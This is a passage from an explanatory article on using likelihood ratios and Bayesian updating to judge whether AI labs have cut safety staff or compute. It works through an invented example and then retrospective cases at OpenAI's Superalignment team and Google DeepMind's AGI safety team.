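P(s | cut) is the probability of seeing the signal if the lab made the cut, and P(s | no cut) is the probability of seeing it if the lab did not, averaged over the rival explanations. Their ratio, the likelihood ratio, favors a cut if it is above 1, counts against one if it is below 1, and is no evidence if it equals 1. With several independent signals, the investigator multiplies the prior odds by each signal's ratio.

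A hypothesis can remain improbable despite a large likelihood ratio if its prior odds are low enough. Lawyers call overlooking this the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives an example in which the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 101 but the prior odds are one in 505 million, so the posterior odds are only about one in five million.

### A worked example

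All the numbers below are invented.

| Signal at the invented lab | Probability if there was a cut | Probability if there was none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer new safety postings than the year before | 65% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Safety's share of profiles clearly down | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Noticeably fewer safety papers | 24% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Ten departures from the team | 10.5% | 4.1% | 2.5 |
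| A former member states, by name, that the team's compute fell | 20% | 5% | 4 |

The figures in the departures row come from the Poisson formula, with assumed averages of 6 departures in a normal year and 12 in a year with a cut. The figures in the other rows are judgments.

The row for papers allows for the possibility that a lab published less because it tightened its publication policy. Suppose that a lab that made no cut has a one-in-five chance of having done so. The chance of noticeably fewer papers is 60% if it did and 10% if it didn't, so the overall chance without a cut is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. With a cut, the chance is only slightly higher, at 24%, because researchers had already started most of the papers that come out in the first year. The ratio is therefore 24% / 20% = 1.2. An investigator who forgot about secrecy would divide by 10% instead and get 2.4, twice what the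 evidence supports.

The five ratios multiply to 1.3 × 2 × 1.2 × 2.5 × 4 = 31.2. A prior of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 31.2 = 7.8. The probability of a cut is 7.8/8.8, or about 89%.

### When signals share a cause

That 89% is too high if the departures and the statement have the same cause. Suppose the former member left with several colleagues after a quarrel with a new manager. When a group leaves angry, there is a fair chance that one of them will complain publicly about compute even if it barely changed. Given the departures, the investigator might therefore assign the statement a ratio of 2 instead of 4. The combined ratio for the two signals then falls from 10 to 5, which lowers the product of all the ratios to 15.6, the odds to 3.9, and the probability to about 80%.

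In general, the ratio for a second signal has to take the first as known:

LR₂ = P(s₂ | s₁, cut)/P(s₂ | s₁, no cut)

Headcount and departures also overlap, because each departure lowers the headcount. If the fall in safety's share of profiles gets a factor of only 1.5 once the departures are known, the estimate drops again, to about 75%.

Evidence can overlap completely or in part. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers after one investigation is one event, however many people and articles it involved. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs evidence about whether AI systems are conscious, illustrates partial overlap with two newspapers that rely on one wire report. They are better evidence than two copies of the same newspaper, but not as good as two independent reports.

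Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula for partial overlap. If k reports have errors of equal size that follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the reports are together worth

k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five reports are worth about 1.7 independent reports, and even a hundred are worth slightly less than two.

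Counting each source only once can undercount the evidence. Shao and colleagues built a model in which each report is right 65% of the time, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or about 1.9. Three agreeing reports from one source have a combined ratio of about 6.4 if their errors are independent, 2.9 if the correlation is 0.3, and 1.9 if they are exact copies. Three employees who heard about a compute cut from the same manager, but who each saw some of its effects, therefore provide stronger evidence than one would.

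Telling a language model to count each source once can make its combined estimate less accurate. When Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol that instruction, both followed it almost exactly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability in the cases where the reports really were independent.

### Which judgment matters most

Doubling the prior odds has the same effect as doubling any one of the likelihood ratios, so whichever of these has the widest range of defensible values matters most. The table shows how the probability of a cut at the invented lab changes with the prior and with the combined ratio for the departures and the statement, which are the strongest evidence.

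| Prior | Ratio of 2.5 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 45% | 62% |
| 10% | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| 20% | 66% | 80% | 89% |
| 40% | 84% | 91% | 95% |

Halving the largest ratio lowers the estimate to 66%, and doubling it raises the estimate to 89%. A prior of 5% gives an estimate of 45%, and a prior of 40% gives 91%, so the prior matters more in this example. Two readers could accept every ratio and still disagree about whether a cut is more likely than not. Publishing the combined ratio of 15.6 next to the final probability lets readers apply their own priors.

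### How estimates become overconfident

Signals that didn't move are evidence against a cut, and investigators who look only for bad news leave them out. Suppose each signal has a 30% chance of falling sharply if there was a cut and a 5% chance if there wasn't. A sharp fall then has a likelihood ratio of 6, and the absence of one has a ratio of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If one of five independent signals falls sharply and the other four don't, the combined ratio is 6 × 0.74⁴, or about 1.8, which raises a prior of 20% to only 31%. Counting only the signal that fell would give 60%.

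Press attention has a similar effect because it differs so much between labs. At a heavily covered lab, perhaps 80% of cuts lead to a press report, but so do 20% of years without a cut, because reporters write about every reorganization. A report then has a ratio of 4, and a year of silence has a ratio of 0.25. At a lab that few reporters follow, the figures might be 20% and 2%. A report there has a ratio of 10, but silence has a ratio of 0.82, which is almost no evidence against a cut. Simply counting stories would make the best-covered lab look like the worst offender.

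Checking many numbers also produces false alarms. Testing five signals at five labs every quarter makes 100 tests a year. At a 5% threshold, about five of them will set off an alarm by chance, so a newsletter that reported each alarm could announce a suspected cut about every ten weeks even if no lab had changed anything. Disease surveillance has the same problem. *Integrating Novel Data Streams to Support Biosurveillance in Commercial Livestock Production Systems* warns that watching several data streams tends to increase the number of false alarms, and that too many false alarms tire users and reduce their confidence in the system. But thresholds that are too strict delay the detection of real outbreaks.

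The usual statistical correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05%. That threshold is far too strict for counts this small. A lab that averages three safety papers a quarter will publish none in about 5% of quarters by chance, so even a quarter with no papers would not set off an alarm under the corrected threshold.

Requiring signals to agree works better than raising an alarm whenever any one of them crosses its threshold. *Methodological challenges to multivariate syndromic surveillance*, a study of Swiss animal health data, describes several such rules, including one that raises an overall alarm only when more than half of the series raise their own. If the rule requires at least two of five independent signals, each with a 5% threshold, it will raise an alarm by chance in about 2.3% of quarters. For five labs, that is roughly one false alarm every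 two years instead of five a year. The rule works less well when something other than a cut, such as a competitor's hiring spree, can affect two signals at once.

An investigator can avoid most of these errors by writing down the indicators and thresholds before the year begins, and by recording growth as carefully as decline. If a drop of a third in safety postings counts as evidence of a cut, a comparable rise should count as evidence against one, with a ratio below 1. Investigators can still report unexpected findings, but should label them as leads and test them on the following year's data.

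### Lags, false alarms and missed cases

The signals also describe different periods and different resources.

| Signal | Typical lag | Main false alarm | Main missed case | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Days or weeks; can fall a year before staff numbers do | The lab filled its vacancies | The lab moves existing staff to other work | Plans to hire people |
| Staff profiles | About six months | People hide or rewrite their profiles | Transferred staff keep their old titles | People |
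| Publications | Nine months to two years | Secrecy or chance | Earlier work keeps papers coming after a cut | Mostly people |
| Departures and statements | Days for well-known staff, months for others | Colleagues follow one another to a rival | People leave quietly and the lab doesn't replace them | People; sometimes compute or authority |
| Leaks and reported reorganizations | Weeks, if they appear at all | Staff change managers but keep doing the same work | Nobody talks to a reporter | People, compute or authority |

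If an investigator suspects a cut in March 2026, job postings are useful that spring, profiles become useful around September, and papers may not be useful until 2027. A steady number of papers in the summer of 2026 should so get a likelihood ratio very close to 1. The investigator can repeat the calculation as later evidence arrives, using the last posterior as the new prior.

Each signal's likelihood ratio should also depend on which resource the hypothesis says was cut. For example, steady job postings, staff profiles and papers should barely lower the probability of a compute cut.

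### Wording the conclusion

*Analytic Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, divides the probabilities that intelligence analysts report into seven named bands, such as "likely" for 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%. The estimate for the invented lab is on the border between these two, which is a good reason to print the number as well as the word.

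ODNI also distinguishes the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that probability, and forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a probability in one sentence. According to National Intelligence University (2024), the 2007 version of the standards required analysts to state a confidence level but never defined the levels, and agencies used them inconsistently. Describing the weakness in the evidence is clearer than using a label such as "moderate confidence".

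A conclusion about the invented lab might read:

Assuming a 20% prior, there is about an 80% probability that the lab cut safety's share of its research staff or of its R&D compute by at least a fifth in 2026. The estimate depends heavily on ten departures and on one former employee's unconfirmed account of the compute budget. It would rise to about 92% if a second person with direct knowledge confirmed that account, and fall to about 54% if the lab showed that it had refilled most of the ten posts by the end of the year. There is no evidence about the team's authority over launches.

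The two alternative figures come from assigning the new evidence a ratio of either 3 or 0.3. Choosing those ratios before the evidence arrives makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome fact later.

The conclusion should not claim more than the hypothesis does. "The lab is gutting safety" can't be checked because it doesn't specify a resource, period or probability. Even the careful version does not establish that the team lost people, since the hypothesis would also be true if only the team's compute had fallen. For a conclusion about staff alone, the investigator should leave out the statement about compute. The same prior then gives about 66%, but the prior should also be a little lower because fewer cuts would qualify.

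### Are the ratios just guesses?

Most of the ratios in the example are guesses, and multiplying them can give a result that looks much more exact than it is. In the British criminal case *R v T*, the Court of Appeal ruled that experts should use likelihood ratios only "where there is a firm statistical base", which most evidence about AI labs lacks.

*Practically-A-Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how badly the method can go wrong. It covers a $100,000 debate over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Six people, including both debaters and both judges, estimated likelihood ratios from much the same evidence, and their results differed by 23 orders of magnitude. Even the four who were not debating differed by a factor of 50, enough to turn an 80% probability into 7%.

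Moderate ratios can also multiply into near certainty. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses an analysis of the same question in which ratios of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12 multiplied to about 14,900. The blogger considered the likelihoods harder to determine than the priors.

Defenders of the method reply that it is a way of reasoning and doesn't require a database. *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* makes this argument against the ruling in *R v T*, though it also says objective measurements are strongly preferable where they exist. An investigator who concludes from the same five signals that a lab has "clearly" cut safety has made the same guesses without writing them down. When the ratios are written down, a critic can argue that the one for the named statement should be 2 instead of 4 and work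 out how much that changes the estimate.

The guesses are still personal. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) argue that Bayesian theory does not support an expert giving other people a ratio to use in their own calculations. *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018) disputes much of their argument but agrees that nobody should accept an expert's ratio without further thought. Lund and Iyer propose recalculating the ratio under a range of assumptions and showing how much it changes.

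For the invented lab, suppose each of the four ratios left after combining the departures with the statement could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they typically change the product by a factor of about 2.25, giving a range of 63% to 90% around the estimate of 80%. If all four ratios are wrong in the same direction, the range is 44% to 95%. The investigator should publish the range along with the estimate. Keeping the ratios modest also limits the effect of any one mistake. In the COVID-19 debate, the two sides disagreed over whether to give a single piece of evidence a ratio of 10,000 or almost nothing, whereas no ratio in the example is above 5.

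Some experimental evidence also favors rough ratios over an overall impression. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models answer forecasting and research questions in two ways. In one, the model read all the evidence and gave a forecast. In the other, it estimated a prior and judged each piece of evidence separately, and a formula combined the results. On a subset of the questions, the second method cut the calibration error, the gap between how confident the forecasts were and how often they were right, from 0.184 to 0.088.

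The exact ratios mattered less than having a prior and grouping related evidence. When Chen and colleagues halved or doubled the weight of all the evidence, the calibration error rose only to about 0.10 or 0.11. When they stopped grouping evidence that came from the same source, it rose to 0.158, and without a prior it reached 0.213, worse than the overall impression. They tested language models on questions with known answers, so the results may not carry over to human investigators studying AI labs. The results still suggest that an investigator with limited time should work on the prior and look for signals with a common cause before deciding whether a ratio should be 2 or 2.5.

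## Testing the method on OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Part of the truth about two real safety teams came out later, so an investigator can go back and see what each signal would have shown at the time. Nobody can check likelihood ratios for an invented lab this way. According to anonymous sources, OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute for at least half of its ten-month life. Google DeepMind's main team for extreme risks, by its own account, almost doubled in size in about 20 months. A reliable method would have flagged OpenAI's team but not Google DeepMind's.

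### The pledge of July 2023

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. They gave themselves four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human and then run it on a huge scale, so the team expected to need compute more than staff. In *24*, an episode of the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Leike said that the team had about 20 people, might have 30 by the end of the year and would probably not exceed 100 within the four years (Filan, 2023).

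*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states OpenAI's compute pledge in two ways. Just after introducing the team, the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the 20% would be used "over the next four years" on "the problem of superintelligence alignment", to which it expected many teams to contribute. Leike explained that "secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI then had or had ordered. He also told 80,000 Hours that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team".

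The pledge was therefore a fixed amount of compute, not a fixed share of the lab's growing total. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units in July 2023 and its total then doubled every year. If it set aside 20 units each year, superintelligence alignment would get 20% of the total in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth. On a generous reading, OpenAI could keep its promise and still steeply cut the share of its compute that went to alignment.

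Press coverage tended to miss this distinction. The South China Morning Post presented the project as taking a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary that was skeptical of the team's research plan, still called the pledge "a real and meaningful commitment". One listener to 80,000 Hours did ask about a relative cut, wondering whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than in alignment. Leike answered about the absolute amount, saying that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment and that the pledge was far more than a threefold increase.

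Someone tracking OpenAI in July 2023 would have recorded a large rise in safety resources, but much of the rise in staff came from regrouping existing employees. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported Leike's statement that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. The old team's work on making current models behave well had moved to other teams and, by Leike's estimate, involved more than 100 people and perhaps hundreds. An investigator who followed only teams with "alignment" in their names would have missed most of these people.

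### What outsiders could see before the team closed

In the summer and autumn of 2023, the hiring signal suggested growth. OpenAI was advertising for research engineers and scientists, including people who had never worked on alignment, and Leike said the team was trying to hire a lot. Nobody seems to have published a monthly count of the team's listings, so it is impossible to say whether they declined later.

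In November, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Sutskever, who was on the board, voted to fire him and gave him the news. After the staff rebelled, Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever lost his board seat.

An investigator watching for changes in authority had good reason to record this, because one of the team's two leaders had just lost a fight with the head of the company. But the consequences for the team were unclear. Some press reports said Sutskever was still leading it remotely. Insiders did not say until May 2024 that he had played no part in directing it since Thanksgiving, and that nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its compute.

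Two events in December made the team look productive but were not good evidence about its compute. The team published a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, but Leike had described closely related experiments to Filan in July, so the research was under way well before the board crisis. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for superintelligence alignment research, but these were for outside researchers, and a lab can fund outsiders generously while turning down its own researchers' requests for chips.

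A lack of papers wouldn't have been good evidence of a problem either. Leike had told 80,000 Hours, "We're not writing a lot of papers." He explained that the team was concentrating on solving particular problems and would write up a result when it found something interesting. An investigator who read that interview in 2023 should have given a low paper count a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Among the countable signals, departures changed first. By mid-May 2024, OpenAI had lost at least six safety researchers from various teams within a few months, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had lost trust in the company's leaders. In April, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers over alleged leaks, including Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team. His firing over an alleged leak is not evidence about the team's resources,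 but it did make the team smaller.

Whether six departures were unusual depends on how many safety researchers OpenAI had. If the six researchers left over five months, a group of 30 would lose 2.4 people on average in that time at OpenAI's usual departure rate, and the chance of losing six or more would be about 4%. A group of 60 would lose about 4.8 on average, and the chance of losing six or more would be about 35%. OpenAI hadn't published how many safety researchers it had, so an outsider in April 2024 could have reasonably argued either that the departures were unusual or that they weren't.

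Most people who had left OpenAI hadn't said why, but the company's exit agreements were still in force, so their silence wasn't reassuring. An investigator who started 2024 by putting the probability of a compute cut at 20% had little reason to change that estimate much before May.

### The resignations and the Fortune report

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

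On May 17, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". This seems to have been the first public statement about the shortage by a named insider. At the likelihood ratio of 4 used for a similar statement about the invented lab, it would have raised a 20% probability to 50%. A higher ratio would have been justified because Leike had led the team day to day.

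Four days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published a much fuller account in Fortune, based on about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked. They said OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter and the team's budget never came close to 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for additional "flex" compute between reviews, but leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

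By the standards for grading leaks, the claim that the team got far less than 20% is strong. Several people made it, and they described a procedure and named the executives involved, which gave others at OpenAI many details they could contradict. But Kahn did not cite any documents or report how much compute the team received. The sources may also have been angry about losing the team.

The sources disagreed about when the team's problems with compute began. Five said that access got worse after the board crisis, while one said the team had struggled from the start. The timing matters because deprioritization means a drop in support. If compute was short from the first week, OpenAI broke its promise of an increase but did not necessarily make a cut. For example, if the pledge was worth ten times the old alignment budget, a team that received a fifth of it would still have had twice as much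 compute as before.

Even the majority's account doesn't prove that the team's compute fell, because a team that asks for more every quarter will get more refusals even while its budget grows. There is strong evidence that OpenAI gave the team much less compute than outsiders expected, moderate evidence that access worsened after November, and weak evidence that the amount declined. The team's closure in May is a clearer case of deprioritization, since it ended a group with its own leaders and agenda.

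*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) provided more support in September 2024. Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". He spoke under his own name, which Kahn's sources had been afraid to do. But his testimony may not be fully independent, because he could have been one of those sources or have relied partly on Leike's posts.

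### What 20% meant

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source mentioned three possible readings. The table applies them to a lab that had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023.

| Reading | Units in the first year | Units in the fourth year | Would 1 or 2 units in the first year break the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year for four years | 20 | 20 | Yes |
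| 5% a year for four years | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, and the rest in the fourth year | 1 to 2 | 14 to 17 | Not yet |

On the last reading, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its promise before the four years end in the summer of 2027. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so the team would never have received most of the compute.

In 2026, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, put the team's compute at 1% to 2%. The summary gives neither the period nor the total that the percentage refers to, so the figure needs to be checked against the magazine's own account. The missing total could change the conclusion. If the total was OpenAI's compute in 2024, and that had tripled since July 2023, then 1% to 2% would equal 3 to 6 units in the table, and the upper end would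 satisfy the 5% reading.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's posts by thanking him and describing an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical work for future ones. They gave no compute figure, but the shift they described is evidence that the team's research had become a lower priority.

In a U.S. Senate (2024) letter that summer, lawmakers asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. Altman replied, in a response NDTV reproduced, that OpenAI was committed, as it had said the previous July, to allocating at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

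That was partly true. OpenAI had said in 2023 that many teams would contribute, and Leike had said that the compute wasn't reserved for his team. But the pledge had covered superintelligence alignment, not all safety work. Under the wider definition, OpenAI might count the work of the hundred or more people making ChatGPT behave well, which would make 20% far easier to reach. The senators' question helped OpenAI by leaving out both "superintelligence" and "secured to date". If they had asked how much of the compute secured by July 2023 had gone to superintelligence alignment so far, OpenAI would have found it harder to answer with a broader promise.

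### Scoring the signals at OpenAI

The table compares each signal with May 21, 2024, the date of Kahn's report.

| Signal | What outsiders could see | Did it move before the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Active recruiting from July 2023 | No known fall |
| Staff numbers | About 20 people in July 2023 and 25 in May 2024 | No, they rose until the team closed |
| Publications | A prominent paper in December 2023 | No |
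| Departures | At least six safety researchers gone by mid-May | Yes, by weeks or months, but ambiguously |
| Departure statements | Leike's posts about compute | Yes, by four days |
| Reported reorganizations | Sutskever's loss of his board seat | Yes, by six months, but only as evidence about authority |

Hiring and publications did look healthy while compute was short. The later paper counts are even more misleading. In the Future of Life Institute's data, OpenAI published two safety papers in 2023 and 12 in 2024. If its publication rate hadn't changed, the chance of two or fewer of the 14 papers appearing in 2023 would be under 1%. An investigator who ran this test would have concluded that OpenAI's safety research was expanding in 2024, the year it dissolved its best-known safety team. Some of the 2024 papers may have come from research that began before the team closed, and others from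 different teams.

The staff numbers were accurate. Over those ten months, the team grew by about a quarter, to 25 people even after the resignations, though Leike had hoped for 30. These numbers show that the team didn't shrink, but they don't show how much compute it had.

Some evidence also came too late to serve as a warning. Three months after the team had closed, Goldman reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left.

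An outsider could have done better than the table suggests by examining the pledge more closely. It had no schedule, no stated total and no published method of counting. Someone could have asked OpenAI in August 2023 how much compute the team would get in its first quarter. The answer would have provided a baseline. If OpenAI had refused to answer, that would at least have shown that the 20% was not yet a budget.

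### Google DeepMind's growing team

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team is the lab's main group working on technical ways to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, an August 2024 update, the team said it had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. By those figures, it was then about 1.9 times its size at the start of 2023 (1.39 × 1.37).

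When a reader asked how large the team was, a team member replied that any number from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on where the boundaries were drawn. The growth rates were based on one boundary, which the member called arbitrary, though other boundaries would probably have given similar rates. Even the figure of 50 left out staff working on the safety of current products or on resistance to attacks.

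The Future of Life Institute counted 13 safety papers from Google DeepMind in 2023, 11 in 2024 and nine in 2025. If the lab's safety team had 40 people in August 2024, it would have had about 29 at the start of that year and 21 at the start of 2023. Its average size would then have risen by roughly 40% from 2023 to 2024, but an estimate based on the number of papers would have shown a 15% decline.

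This decline would have set off a false alarm under the one-fifth threshold suggested earlier, though not until 2025. The fall from 13 papers to 11 in 2024 was too small to cross the threshold, but the fall to nine by 2025 was large enough. A drop from 13 to nine happens by chance about a quarter of the time, so an investigator who checked whether it could be due to chance would not have raised the alarm.

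A competing explanation was that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, as the Financial Times reported on April 1, 2025. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper as saying that the embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. The report drew on seven current and former scientists at the lab, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

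Some safety research seems especially likely to be restricted by such rules. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Finding weaknesses in models is a large part of safety researchers' work.

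An embargo, like a slower review, causes only a temporary gap in publications. Requiring several approvals could have a lasting effect if researchers decide that publishing isn't worth the trouble. Strauss and colleagues found that the lab's output of generative AI papers on all subjects had already dropped steeply in 2024, so a comparison with its other research would also have suggested secrecy.

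### Newer evidence on the team's size

Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a growth rate for the team since August 2024. Stephen McAleese's outside estimate of 30 FTEs in September 2025 is at the bottom of the range the team gave a year earlier. The two figures are probably just based on different definitions of the team, but someone who compared his estimate with the middle of that range would have inferred that the team had lost a quarter of its staff.

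The team's next major update, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), also gives no headcount, but it explains why papers have become a poorer guide to the team's size. Most of the group that studies AI oversight had been running experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge, and had not yet published the results. Most of the work on mitigations was also unpublished. The team was putting more effort into getting its methods into Google's products, which produces fewer papers than research on future systems.

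Work had also moved outside the team. In 2024, the team did much of the work on the lab's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. By 2026, that work involved "a huge number of teams across Google". A roster limited to the original team would leave those people out, but including them might show an enormous increase in safety staff, partly because people elsewhere had added safety duties to their existing jobs.

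How an investigator counts work by outside collaborators could reverse the trend in publications. Shah and Farquhar say the team advised on more than 70 pieces of external work in two years. An investigator who included that work only from 2024 onward would find a large increase in publications instead of the slight decline in the lab's own papers.

The team was hiring in July 2026 for multiple roles across all its research areas, two of which were relatively new. It had therefore probably grown since 2024, though some of the hiring could have been to replace people who left. Farquhar and Shah also told applicants in the job announcement that the team had significant support from leadership and substantial compute.

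Those assurances deserve some weight, since people who joined and found them false would soon complain. But Leike was also recruiting in the summer of 2023 when he said he was pretty confident that his team could get more compute if it needed it and had a good plan. He seems to have been sincere, yet within a year he wrote about struggling to get it. A safety leader can honestly describe the support a team has today without knowing how long it will last.

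### How much two cases can prove

At OpenAI, the dispute was over compute, and most of the evidence came from anonymous sources. The known change at Google DeepMind was in headcount, and the evidence came from the team itself, which wanted to attract applicants and decided whom to count in its growth figures. Those figures could be accurate even if the team's compute per person fell while its staff doubled. Nobody outside either company has checked the underlying records.

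Hindsight also makes some signals look more informative than they were. Kahn's sources later explained how Sutskever's loss of his board seat mattered, but in December 2023 an investigator would have had to pick it out from many other consequences of the crisis, including changes that had no effect on safety work.

The test can't measure how often leaks reveal a cut, because the Superalignment case is usable only because of a leak. If OpenAI had withheld resources from another team and nobody had leaked it, that team wouldn't be a test case, so leaks would appear to reveal every cut.

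With only one case of each kind, even a clear result is compatible with almost any error rate. A signal that detects 80% of compute shortages would miss one in five, so its failure at OpenAI could be due to chance, and a signal that detects only 10% would occasionally succeed.

For a fairer test, an investigator would choose the teams before knowing the outcomes, record the signals and an estimated probability of a cut for each team, and wait for better information to emerge. This would take years. If five labs each had a 20% chance of making a substantial cut in any year, the investigator could expect only about three cuts in three years, and some of those might never become public.
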